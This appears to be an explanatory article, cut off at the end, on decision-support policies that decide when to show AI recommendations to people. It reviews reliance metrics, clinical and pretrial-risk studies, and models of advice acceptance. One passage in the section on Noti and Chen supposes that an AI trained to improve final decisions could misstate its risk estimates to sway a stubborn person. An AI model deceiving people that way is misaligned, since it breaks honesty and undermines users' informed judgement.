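# Decision-support policies that choose when to show AI advice

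## What a decision-support policy does, and why constant advice can lower accuracy

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the decision to them. For example, when a radiologist looks for a fracture or a bank officer weighs a loan, the system can show a recommendation from an AI model trained on past cases. Usually the system gives constant advice, which means it shows the recommendation on every case. A decision-support policy is instead a rule that chooses what help to show each person on each case. The person may see the full recommendation, part of it, a shorter list of possible answers, or nothing. The simplest policies give selective advice, which means they show a recommendation on some cases and nothing on others.

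A system that chooses when to show AI advice has five parts. The recommending model gives an answer for each case, usually with a probability. The reliance model predicts what the person will decide with and without the recommendation. The third part is a list of possible displays, which has two entries if the system can only show or hide the recommendation. The fourth is an objective that scores the result, often by the accuracy of the final decision, though it can also count the person's time, what they learn, or their fatigue from constant alerts. The fifth is a method for learning the policy from data. A designer can add the other four parts without retraining the recommending model.

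### Reliance, and two ways to grade it

Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI's recommendation. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people sometimes rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Most designers hope for complementarity, which means that a person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone.

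Researchers count over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted every wrong final answer that matched wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had given that answer before seeing the advice. Another ten looked only at cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. This narrower count is the useful one for a policy because it isolates the decisions that the advice could have changed.

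Both counts depend on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. If two loan applications have identical features and get the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice is "appropriate" once and "inappropriate" once, although nothing distinguished the cases when the officer decided. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person relies well if they accept the recommendation whenever they should expect the AI to outperform them. Someone who is right 60% of the time and follows a model that is right 99.999% of the time has relied well, even when the model errs.

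A policy has to choose a display before anyone knows the outcome, so only the strategy standard, which judges a choice by its expected result, can guide it. Outcomes can later be used to improve the policy's estimates. If the policy has only the overall track records of the person and the AI, the best strategy is always to follow whichever is more accurate. Fok and Weld point out that this can never produce complementarity, where the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Complementarity requires information about the particular case.

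### The value of showing advice

Consider a task with two possible answers, and assume that people keep their own answer when the advice agrees with it. Showing the recommendation then matters only where the person, left alone, would disagree with the model. In every such case exactly one of them is right. Let $q_+$ be the share of cases in which the person alone would be wrong and the model is right, and $q_-$ the share in which the person alone would be right and the model is wrong. Let $a_+$ and $a_-$ be the rates at which the person accepts the advice in those two situations. Accepting right advice repairs an error and accepting wrong advice creates one, so the change in accuracy from showing the recommendation is

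$$\Delta = q_+\,a_+ \;-\; q_-\,a_-$$

A doctor might accept correct advice at a rate of 0.6 and wrong advice at a rate of 0.7, because the model's mistakes look convincing. On hip scans, $q_+$ is 0.20 and $q_-$ is 0.15, so showing the advice changes accuracy by 0.20 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.12 − 0.105, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. On wrist scans, the doctor makes fewer errors that the model's advice could correct, so $q_+$ is 0.10 while $q_-$ is still 0.15. The change in accuracy is then 0.06 − 0.105, a loss of 4.5 percentage points.

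If the doctor reads equal numbers of both, constant advice leaves them 1.5 points less accurate than no advice at all. Showing the recommendation on hip scans only gives a gain of 0.75 points. Constant advice breaks even when hip scans make up three quarters of the work, and even above that share the doctor would do better with the wrist advice switched off. (All this assumes that the doctor reacts to a recommendation in the same way once some scans come without one. That may not hold if the doctor starts to read meaning into silence.)

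The rule requires more than comparing the model's accuracy with the doctor's. Showing advice can lower the doctor's accuracy even where the model is more accurate, and can raise it where the model is less accurate. With $q_+$ at 0.16 and $q_-$ at 0.15, the model is one point more accurate than the doctor, but showing its advice still lowers the doctor's accuracy by 0.9 points. On wrists, the model is 5 points less accurate than the doctor, but a doctor who could spot bad advice and accepted only 20% of it would gain 3 points from the recommendations.

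The assumption about agreement simplifies the condition. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version without it in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*. Their condition also adds the cases where the person and the model were both wrong but the final answer was right, and subtracts those where both were right but the final answer was wrong.

### An older rule for interruptions

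The arithmetic has an ancestor in office software. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and could open the user's calendar unasked. LookOut estimated from the text of a message the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. Acting when the user wants help brings a benefit $B$ over doing nothing, and acting when the user does not want help brings a cost $C$. Expected utility favours action when $pB > (1-p)C$, which gives a threshold:

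$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so $C$ rises and the program should need more certainty before it acts. Horvitz also included a third option, asking the user a question. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, which produces two thresholds. The program stays silent at probabilities below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

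The rule for advice has the same form. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. The benefit of showing the advice is $a_+$ and the harm is $a_-$, so the doctor in the example has a threshold of 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. The advice should therefore appear on hip scans, where $p$ is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, but not on wrist scans, where $p$ is 0.40.

A bad guess by LookOut wasted a moment of the user's attention, and the user could close the window. Bad advice, by contrast, does most of its harm when the person accepts it, so a designer cannot estimate that harm without estimating how the person will react.

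### What clinical counts look like

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI system, and then gave a final diagnosis. Both acceptance rates follow from the published counts:

| Study | Clinician wrong, AI right (share of decisions) | Right advice accepted | Clinician right, AI wrong (share of decisions) | Wrong advice accepted | Change in accuracy (points) |
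|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 18% | 16% | 14% | 9% | +1.0 |
| Electrocardiograms | 21% | 41% | 10% | 14% | +7.1 |
| Spinal X-rays | 16% | 81% | 17% | 10% | +9.4 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 20% | 37% | 9% | 15% | +4.9 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 12% | 34% | 9% | 15% | +2.6 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 12% | 34% | 15% | 22% | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 10% | 77% | 14% | 36% | +3.4 |

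The last column includes the cases where clinician and AI agreed and the final answer differed from both.

Advice raised average accuracy in all seven studies, so none of them shows a net loss like the one in the wrist scans. The clinicians were also more discerning than the imaginary doctor, since they accepted right advice more often than wrong advice in every study. They had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, which may have helped them resist bad advice. Their acceptance rates may not carry over to systems that show the recommendation from the start.

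Advice can raise average accuracy and still turn many correct decisions into errors. In the colorectal study, advice corrected 827 of 10,580 decisions but made 540 correct ones wrong. A policy with perfect foresight would have withheld advice in those 540 cases, adding about 5 percentage points of accuracy. This is the most that withholding advice could recover from this source, since no real policy has such foresight. In the knee, electrocardiogram, bleeding and small-bowel studies, that maximum is only about 1.5 points.

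In those four studies, clinicians with advice also remained less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's readiness to correct it, but their counts fit under-reliance on the AI better. In the knee study, clinicians overrode wrong advice 202 times and accepted it 21 times, but they also rejected right advice 238 times and accepted it only 46 times. The other three studies show the same tendency. Hiding recommendations doesn't help people who already ignore good ones, so a policy that can only show or hide advice would have done little for these clinicians.

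### The pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving input from an AI. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On tasks where people chose among fixed options, this second effect was −0.27.

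On average, AI advice improved people's performance, although this result is sometimes cited as if it showed the opposite. The loss is relative to giving the whole task to either the human or the AI, whichever was better alone, and it was concentrated in cases where the AI was better. In those cases the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone, but when the human was better, it scored 0.46 above the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. An experiment they discuss, by Cabrera and colleagues, is consistent with this. It used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with advice, while people who scored 81% alone at classifying birds reached 90%. Across the pooled experiments, adding explanations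 or confidence scores made no significant difference.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer synthesis of research on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, screen and code the studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the agreement in direction with their earlier synthesis deserves more weight than the exact values.

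Both numbers may reflect the design of the experiments rather than a fact about people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that the typical study ran a single session with a median of 30 trials and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. In studies that gave explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so this is a correlation. If it holds up, poor acceptance rates are partly a product of short experiments, and the case for withholding advice would weaken somewhat as people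 gained practice.

### Advising is not deferring

Under a decision-support policy, the person always makes the final decision. Related research builds deferral systems, in which software sends each case either to the model or to the person, and, as Campagner and colleagues stress, only one of them makes the final judgment.

With the numbers used above, deferral looks better than selective advice. Sending hip scans to the model gains 5 points on those scans and leaving wrist scans to the doctor changes nothing, so an even mix gains 2.5 points, against 0.75 for selective advice. Advice may still be the better choice if law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, or if the doctor is good at rejecting wrong recommendations. If the doctor accepted only 0.2 of the wrong advice, showing every recommendation would gain 9 points on hips and 3 on wrists, an average of 6, which is more than any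 assignment of whole scan types could achieve. The more accurate design therefore depends on the two acceptance rates. The designer of a decision-support policy has to estimate these for each person and each kind of case, while a deferral system doesn't need them because nobody receives advice.

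## Predicting what a person will decide with and without advice

For each person and kind of case, the reliance model has to supply the two disagreement rates and two acceptance rates that the rule for showing advice needs.

### Half of every case is missing

A doctor reads a scan either with advice or without it, so researchers can observe only one of the two decisions. The decision she would have made in the other case is called a counterfactual, and no amount of data on other scans can reveal it for this one.

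One way around the problem is to ask people for an answer before they see the advice, as the seven clinical studies did. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used the same procedure, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system. If the answer is a number, comparing the first and final answers also shows how far the person moved toward the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it entirely). *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 for a company's AI system (95% interval 0.42 to 0.79) and 0.55 for a personal one (0.36 to 0.70) on this scale. The intervals overlap substantially, so the difference may be noise.

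Answering before seeing advice changes people's behaviour. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) list it among the techniques that lower reliance in *Who Should I Trust*, and Li, Lu and Yin (2024) warn in *Decoding AI's Nudge* that it may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The clinicians' acceptance rates may therefore be lower than they would be in systems that show advice immediately. It is unclear how much this affects accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the recommendation from the start.

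Randomly assigning whether doctors see advice makes it possible to estimate how often they accept it without first asking for their unaided answer. Suppose that, on hip scans the model gets right, doctors are correct 73% of the time alone and 89% of the time with advice. If advice that agrees with a doctor never changes her answer, the advice corrects 16 of every 27 errors, an acceptance rate of about 0.6. This is an average for hip scans and can't show which scans the advice helped with.

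### Estimating whether the person would be right alone

People tend to handle similar problems in similar ways, so their past decisions on similar cases are a reasonable basis for predicting the next one. But one person has rarely decided enough similar cases, so Ma and colleagues add simulated decisions. They did this for a task where people judged from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

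The method first collects the person's decisions on a small sample of profiles. It fits a decision tree to them, which produces rules of the form "if the education level is high and the hours are long, answer yes". The person then edits any rules that don't match their own reasoning. For a new profile, the software finds the nearest profiles with known incomes, applies the person's rules to each, and counts how often the rules give the right answer, with closer profiles counting for more. A distance-weighted estimate of this kind has the form

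$$\hat p_H(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat h(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\hat h$ stands for the person's rules, $y_i$ is the true answer for neighbour $i$, $w_i$ is a weight that falls with distance, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the rules are right and 0 otherwise. If the rules are right on three of five equally close neighbours, the estimate is 0.6.

In a study with 30 crowd workers, Ma and colleagues report that this method was effective, compared with the usual method based on the AI's confidence alone, at finding cases where either the person or the AI was right but not both. But the estimate depends on people recognising their own rules, and someone may approve a tidy rule that they don't follow.

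With a probability $p_H$ that the person is right and $p_{AI}$ that the model is right, a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the expected accuracy with advice. After rearrangement, the change from showing the recommendation is

$$(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,a_+ \;-\; p_H\,(1-p_{AI})\,a_-$$

This is the earlier rule with the added assumption that the person's errors and the model's errors are independent. If both tend to err on the same blurry scans, they will disagree less often than the formula predicts. Estimating both probabilities case by case removes part of that prediction error, because a blurry scan then lowers both. The formula still needs the acceptance rates.

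### Predicting acceptance from confidence and stakes

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, model the decision to accept AI advice as a rough cost-benefit calculation. They asked 211 people to predict, without help, whether borrowers would default on loans, and to state their confidence. They used these answers to train a neural network to predict the average person's decision and confidence on any loan. Another 404 people then judged 40 loans each, seeing the AI's prediction and confidence but never learning whether their own answers were right. A right answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 points in one group and 20 in the other.

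The model that fitted best works in stages. It takes the AI's stated confidence and the person's own belief that the AI's answer is right, moves both towards 50%, and combines them as if they were independent pieces of evidence. It then distorts the result, since people tend to misjudge probabilities in regular ways. Call the distorted belief $b$. The remaining equations reduce to one line:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})}=\delta\,(1+\beta)(2b-1)+\kappa\,s\,(c_h-\tfrac12)$$

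Here $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the reward for a right one, and $\delta$ measures how sensitive the person is to the payoffs. The second term represents the influence of the person's own answer, where $c_h$ is their confidence in it, $s$ is +1 if it matches the AI's and −1 if it doesn't, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the influence. A confident person who disagrees with the AI is therefore less likely to accept its answer, even if $b$ stays the same.

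The distortion also depended on the stakes. With the fitted values, a combined belief of 60% counted as about 69% when the penalty for errors was small and 56% when it was large. People facing the larger penalty doubted the AI more and put more weight on their own judgement. An acceptance rate measured in a low-stakes trial may therefore be higher than the rate in a hospital or a bank.

The network matched the average person's unaided decision 78.3% of the time, and its error in predicting confidence averaged 5.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues scored each model of advice acceptance by the probability it gave to the choices people made. Their best model only matched logistic regression, though its performance varied less. Versions that ignored the person's own judgement did worse than the regression. A reliance model therefore needs an estimate of the unaided decision, but its psychological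 structure helps explain choices more than it helps predict them. All these models describe an average person, and individuals will often differ from that average.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* predicts a person's decisions with and without advice from a single set of weights. Its model assumes that a person working alone decides by a weighted sum of the case's features. A recommendation shifts every weight towards the AI's answer if the person tends to trust AI, or away from it if they don't, and the shift grows with the AI's stated confidence. Li and colleagues report that this model predicted people's decisions in a diabetes task better than the alternatives they tried, even with limited training data. The model treats each decision separately, so a bad experience with the AI on one case doesn't change the prediction for the next.

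### Reliance that shifts with experience

In a hidden Markov model, a person moves between states that nobody can observe directly, and each state makes some actions more likely. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used three such states, which they interpreted as low, medium and high trust. Each of their 245 participants judged incomes from 20 profiles with help from an AI that was right on 15, and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

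The model has three parts. The first uses the person's background and the first profile to predict their initial state. The second gives the probability of moving to another state, based on the current profile and on what happened last time. The third gives the probability of accepting the recommendation in each state. For hidden states $z$ and decisions $d$, the model multiplies them together:

$$P(z,d)=P(z_1\mid x_1,o)\prod_{t=2}^{T}P(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,e_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(d_t\mid z_t,x_t,e_{t-1})$$

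Here $o$ is the person's background, $x_t$ is the current profile with its stakes, and $e_{t-1}$ records whether the person accepted the previous recommendation and whether that recommendation was right. For a new person, the software finds the sequence of states that best explains their decisions so far and uses the last state to predict their next decision.

In the fitted model, people in the high-trust state who had just accepted a recommendation were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the recommendation turned out right than if it turned out wrong. Li and colleagues scored predictions with macro-F1, which gives acceptances and rejections equal weight even if one is much more common. On this measure, their model beat logistic regression, two other machine-learning methods, an adapted version of the cost-benefit model and a model with an explicit formula for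 trust. Removing the previous outcome from the model worsened its predictions more than removing the details of the case.

Wang and colleagues had also tested for carry-over between loans by allowing for a tendency to repeat the previous choice to accept or reject, and their best estimate of that tendency was zero. The studies differ in several ways, but feedback is a plausible explanation for the contrast, since people who never learn whether the AI was right have little reason to revise their opinion of it. A hidden-state model therefore looks most useful where outcomes arrive quickly, unlike in lending, where a loan officer may wait three years to see a default.

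Later work has applied the same structure to robots. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models the person supervising a robot as being in one of two trust states, high or low. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a similar model to people's reactions to delivery robots. *When not to help* (2025) also tracks whether the user is still paying attention to the advice.

A person's hidden state, such as their trust in the AI, is still hard to infer. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an AI assistant that adapted to the user's trust reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but the experiment gave the assistant the trust level after each interaction. Simple rules for guessing trust from the user's history were poor at identifying moments when it was low or high. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains that a fuller model is hard to compute because the number of possible mental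 histories grows with every step, and checking each one means simulating the person's reasoning. Asking people about their trust doesn't solve the problem either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a trust questionnaire explained only 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong cases

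Even an accurate prediction of how often someone accepts advice may not explain why they lose accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It divides the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones.

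In the earlier example, the doctor and the model disagree on 60 of the 100 hip scans and 100 wrist scans, and the model is right on 30 of those 60. When they disagree, she accepts 60% of the model's right advice and 70% of its wrong advice, so she accepts its advice in 39 of the 60 cases, or 65%.

| How the 60 disagreements are settled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always the doctor's own answer | 30 |
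| Always the model's answer | 30 |
| Model on hips, doctor on wrists (58% acceptance) | 35 |
| Best possible choice of cases at 65% acceptance | 34.2 |
| The doctor's actual decisions with advice | 27 |

The doctor falls 8 decisions short of the best use of the two answers. Accepting the AI's advice too often accounts for only 0.8 of them, and discrimination loss accounts for the other 7.2. (To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 5, the number of decisions between the best use and the better of the two fixed rules.) Telling her to trust the AI a little less would therefore barely help. If the system hides the wrist advice, she gets 31.5 decisions right, which recovers 4.5 of the 8, because she no longer has to judge when to accept that advice.

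Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed real data from Bansal and colleagues, who had asked people to answer law-school admission questions with AI advice and suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. People did accept too much advice, but this accounted for little of their loss, most of which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because nearly every question is unique, so the main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker with knowledge that no real person could have. A more conservative calculation supported the same conclusions.

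*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. A single acceptance rate per person would not show that ability, and Guo and colleagues can measure it only where they have the answer the person gave before getting the advice.

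### Which radiologists gain from advice

A designer could skip much of this modelling if a person's traits predicted how much advice would help them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether they do with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 possible findings on chest X-rays. One group of 107 radiologists read 30 cases alone and 30 others with AI predictions, while the other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. All the radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how much closer the AI predictions brought these answers to the reference probability.

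The effect varied between radiologists, from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, averaged over all findings. But years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When a model combined all three, radiologists with smaller predicted gains actually gained 0.09 points, and those with larger predicted gains gained 0.07. Each estimate was uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest link between these traits and benefit.

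Radiologists' skill didn't predict how much they gained from AI either. A radiologist who misreads a scan through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same scans to measure both skill and improvement, this recovery looks like a benefit of AI for weak readers. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between skill and improvement when they measured them this way, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

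Other imaging studies give little reason to target advice by seniority. *The virtual reference radiologist* reported the largest improvements among inexperienced readers, but the overall gain, from 181 to 188 correct out of 240, was not statistically significant. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists.

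The AI's error was a much better predictor. Radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, but got worse by 16.8 when it was off by more than 80. This error isn't known in advance, though a well-calibrated model's stated confidence gives some warning. Yu and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to measure each radiologist's response to the AI directly, on cases that resemble their own patients.

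### New users, new models and rare cases

Measuring a new user's decisions directly takes time, so the model in *Decoding AI's Nudge* starts from an average of earlier users and discards any weights that conflict with the person's own decisions as they come in. Research on predicting preferences suggests that even a few observations can be very informative. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model's initial guesses about a new user improved predictions at first, but on three of seven datasets the advantage in accuracy disappeared after a single real choice.

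A person's reactions to advice take longer to learn, because they can be observed only when the person and the model disagree. If the doctor in the example reads 20 hip scans and 20 wrist scans, she will disagree with the model about 12 times, and the model will be right in about 6 of those cases. From those six cases, the designer could estimate her acceptance rate for right advice at 0.6, give or take 0.2. If her acceptance rate for wrong advice were equally uncertain, the designer could not tell whether showing her the hip recommendations helps or harms.

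When designers replace the AI model, they can run the new one on old cases that people decided alone, and recalculate how often the person and the model would each be right when they disagree. But they can't tell from the old data how people will react to the new model's mistakes. For example, users who learned to distrust the old model on wrist scans may keep rejecting advice on those scans after an update has fixed the problem.

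Decisions in rare cases remain hard to predict even with a stable model and familiar users. Yu and colleagues had more than 176,000 observations in which the AI was within 20 points of the truth, but only 371 in which it was off by more than 80. The estimated harm in the second group has a 95% interval from 9.4 to 24.3 points. Those 371 observations average fewer than three for each of the 140 radiologists, too few to estimate how any one of them responds to a serious error.

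## Showing advice only when it should improve the decision at hand

The simplest decision-support policy shows a recommendation when doing so should make the current decision more accurate, and ignores any effect on how the person handles later cases. To apply it, a designer has to know what the person would decide alone, which a reliance model can only estimate. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) avoided the need for this estimate by asking people for their own answer first.

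### Timing advice by the person's first answer

The task comes from American criminal courts, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Participants read a short description of a defendant that gave their age, gender, race, alleged offence and any criminal record. They then estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, how likely the defendant was to be re-arrested or miss a court date if released. A risk algorithm from an earlier study, trained on 47,141 released defendants, made its own estimate without using race or gender. The policy then either showed the participant this estimate and let them revise their answer, or kept their first answer.

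The policy is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Noti and Chen trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without advice. They labelled a prediction "advise" if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's, and "do not advise" otherwise. They labelled a third of the predictions "advise". To get more training data, they added copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulated further human answers. To decide whether to show advice in a new case, the policy uses the description of the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first answer.

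This policy does not model how people react to advice. Its training labels show which estimate was better, but not whether the person would have accepted the better one. Under the basic rule for showing advice, this amounts to assuming that people accept right and wrong advice at the same rate. The simplification does little harm if people accept most of the advice they see, as they did here.

Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the advising policy because a single model trained to improve the final answer could learn to exaggerate. For example, it might report a risk of 70% when its best estimate is 50%, if that would bring a stubborn person's answer closer to 50%. With two models, the algorithm is trained only for accuracy, and the policy can only show or hide its estimate. The separation also let them isolate the effect of timing, since every group could use the same algorithm.

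### How much better timing helped

Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five conditions. Each person judged 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions.

| Condition | When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
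| Random advice | On a random quarter of predictions | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Constant advice | Always, after their own answer | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned policy | When the policy predicted it was more accurate (37%) | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Perfect timing | Exactly when it was more accurate (39%) | 0.825 | 0.653 |

Both scores use the error, the distance between the stated risk and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the release terms and 0 if not. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. If the estimate is 30% and the defendant then misses court, the error is 0.7, so the linear score is 0.30 and the quadratic score is 0.51.

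The learned policy beat constant advice on both scores, and the differences were statistically significant. On the quadratic score, the gain was only 0.011, and the published margins of error are consistent with a gain of about 0.002 to 0.020. Constant advice had improved on no advice by 0.051, so the learned policy increased the benefit of having the algorithm by about a fifth. Perfect timing would have added five times as much as the learned policy did.

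The linear score is a poor guide here, despite its much more impressive gain of 0.044, because it favours answers close to the more common outcome. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered 0% every time would score about 0.67, higher than the group with perfect timing. People under the learned policy gave 0% in 11% of their first answers, compared with 2% under constant advice. The algorithm never gave 0%, and people who saw its estimate every time mostly stopped giving it too. Some of the linear gain therefore probably comes from lower answers and has little to do with well-timed advice.

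The quadratic score, which Noti and Chen used to set participants' bonuses, doesn't have this flaw, because people maximise their expected score by stating the risk they believe in. The learned policy improved the predictions of lay crowdworkers who were bad at the task, but their score of about 0.78 was the same as someone would have got by ignoring the descriptions and answering 30% every time. The algorithm alone scored 0.80.

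The policy made the right choice about whether to advise in 74.1% of cases. Never advising would have been right in 62.5% of the same cases, because in those the person's first answer was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. About a third of the estimates the policy revealed were no better than the person's own.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

Noti and Chen also converted the answers into labels, counting any risk above 30% as "high". Under constant advice, participants labelled 38.0% of the defendants who kept their terms as high-risk, and the learned policy cut this to 22.9%. But the share of violators labelled low-risk rose from 41.8% to 51.4%.

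Among 1,000 defendants with the same violation rate, this amounts to about 102 fewer false alarms and 31 more missed violations. The learned policy is preferable only if a missed violation is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy scores can't determine how to weigh unnecessary detention against crimes and missed court dates.

The changes also differed by race. False alarms fell from 45.6% to 31.9% for black defendants and from 29.7% to 13.2% for white defendants. Under constant advice, participants missed 51.3% of white violators and 38.6% of black violators. The learned policy narrowed that gap to 5 percentage points, mainly because participants missed more black violators.

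### Scarce advice gets a stronger response

People under constant advice moved on average 32% of the way from their first answer to the algorithm's estimate, while people under the learned policy moved 81%. To test whether rarity itself mattered, Noti and Chen looked within the random-advice group, where chance determined how many estimates each person saw. People who saw fewer estimates followed them more closely, with a correlation of −0.29 between the frequency of advice and how far people moved towards it. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and suspect that people get used to frequent advice and stop paying attention to it.

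The correlation is modest, and rarity may not explain the whole gap between the groups. Under the learned policy, people read that their prediction was likely to have a high error before they saw a suggested number. The constant-advice group saw no warning, so the gap between the two groups could come from the wording as well as the timing. But the random-advice group saw a neutral message and still moved 77% of the way toward the suggested number, which suggests that the warning was not the main cause.

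A cleaner test would give everyone advice of the same quality and vary only whether some of it is missing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses this design with an AI financial adviser that is always right. One group gets advice on all eight tasks, and another gets it on six.

If the scarcity effect is real, acceptance rates measured under constant advice will underestimate acceptance in a selective system. Random advice appeared on a quarter of predictions but produced about 70% of the improvement that constant advice did. A stronger response to advice makes good timing more valuable. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) similarly reports that its learned policy for disclosing information was more beneficial when people followed the advice. A stronger response also makes the policy's mistakes more harmful. Judges may respond differently because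 they have experience to weigh against the algorithm's estimate, and Noti and Chen caution that their results may not carry over to experts.

### Hiding advice or delaying it

Ma and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to be right about an income profile, then compared hiding advice with gentler options, all based on that estimate. When only the person or only the AI was right, comparing the estimate with the AI's confidence picked the right one 76.4% of the time, against 66.7% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone.

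In the main experiment, 289 crowdworkers judged 20 profiles under one of five conditions. The AI was right on 70% of them. People working alone got 72.1% right, and seeing the AI's recommendation with its confidence left them at 72.0%. The other three groups used the new estimates:

- One group saw both estimated chances of being right beside the recommendation, and reached 75.8%.
- For another, the software hid the recommendation when the person was more likely to be right, and showed only an explanation of the AI's reasoning. This group reached 75.4%.
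- The last group always saw the recommendation eventually, but had to answer first when they were more likely to be right. They reached 76.7%.

Only the last group did significantly better than the AI-confidence group at the 5% level (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for each of the others). It got about one more answer right in every 20.

Hiding recommendations protected people from some bad advice but also kept good advice from them. When the software rated the person as more likely to be right but the AI was correct, the group with hidden recommendations did significantly worse than the other two. When the AI was wrong in such cases, that group did better than the group that saw both chances. Asking people to answer first gave them some protection from bad advice and still let them see the good advice.

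Ma and colleagues also found that when the AI was unsure but correct, hiding its recommendations did worse than showing its confidence. They suggest that people who often saw no recommendation learned to do without the AI, which would be the opposite of the scarcity effect. A simpler explanation is that the software had hidden many of those correct recommendations.

### Counting the cost of a second look

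Accurate advice is not always worth an expert's time. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to look at the scan again, and may stop using the system if this happens too often. In *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) include this burden in the training objective for an AI adviser called TeamRules.

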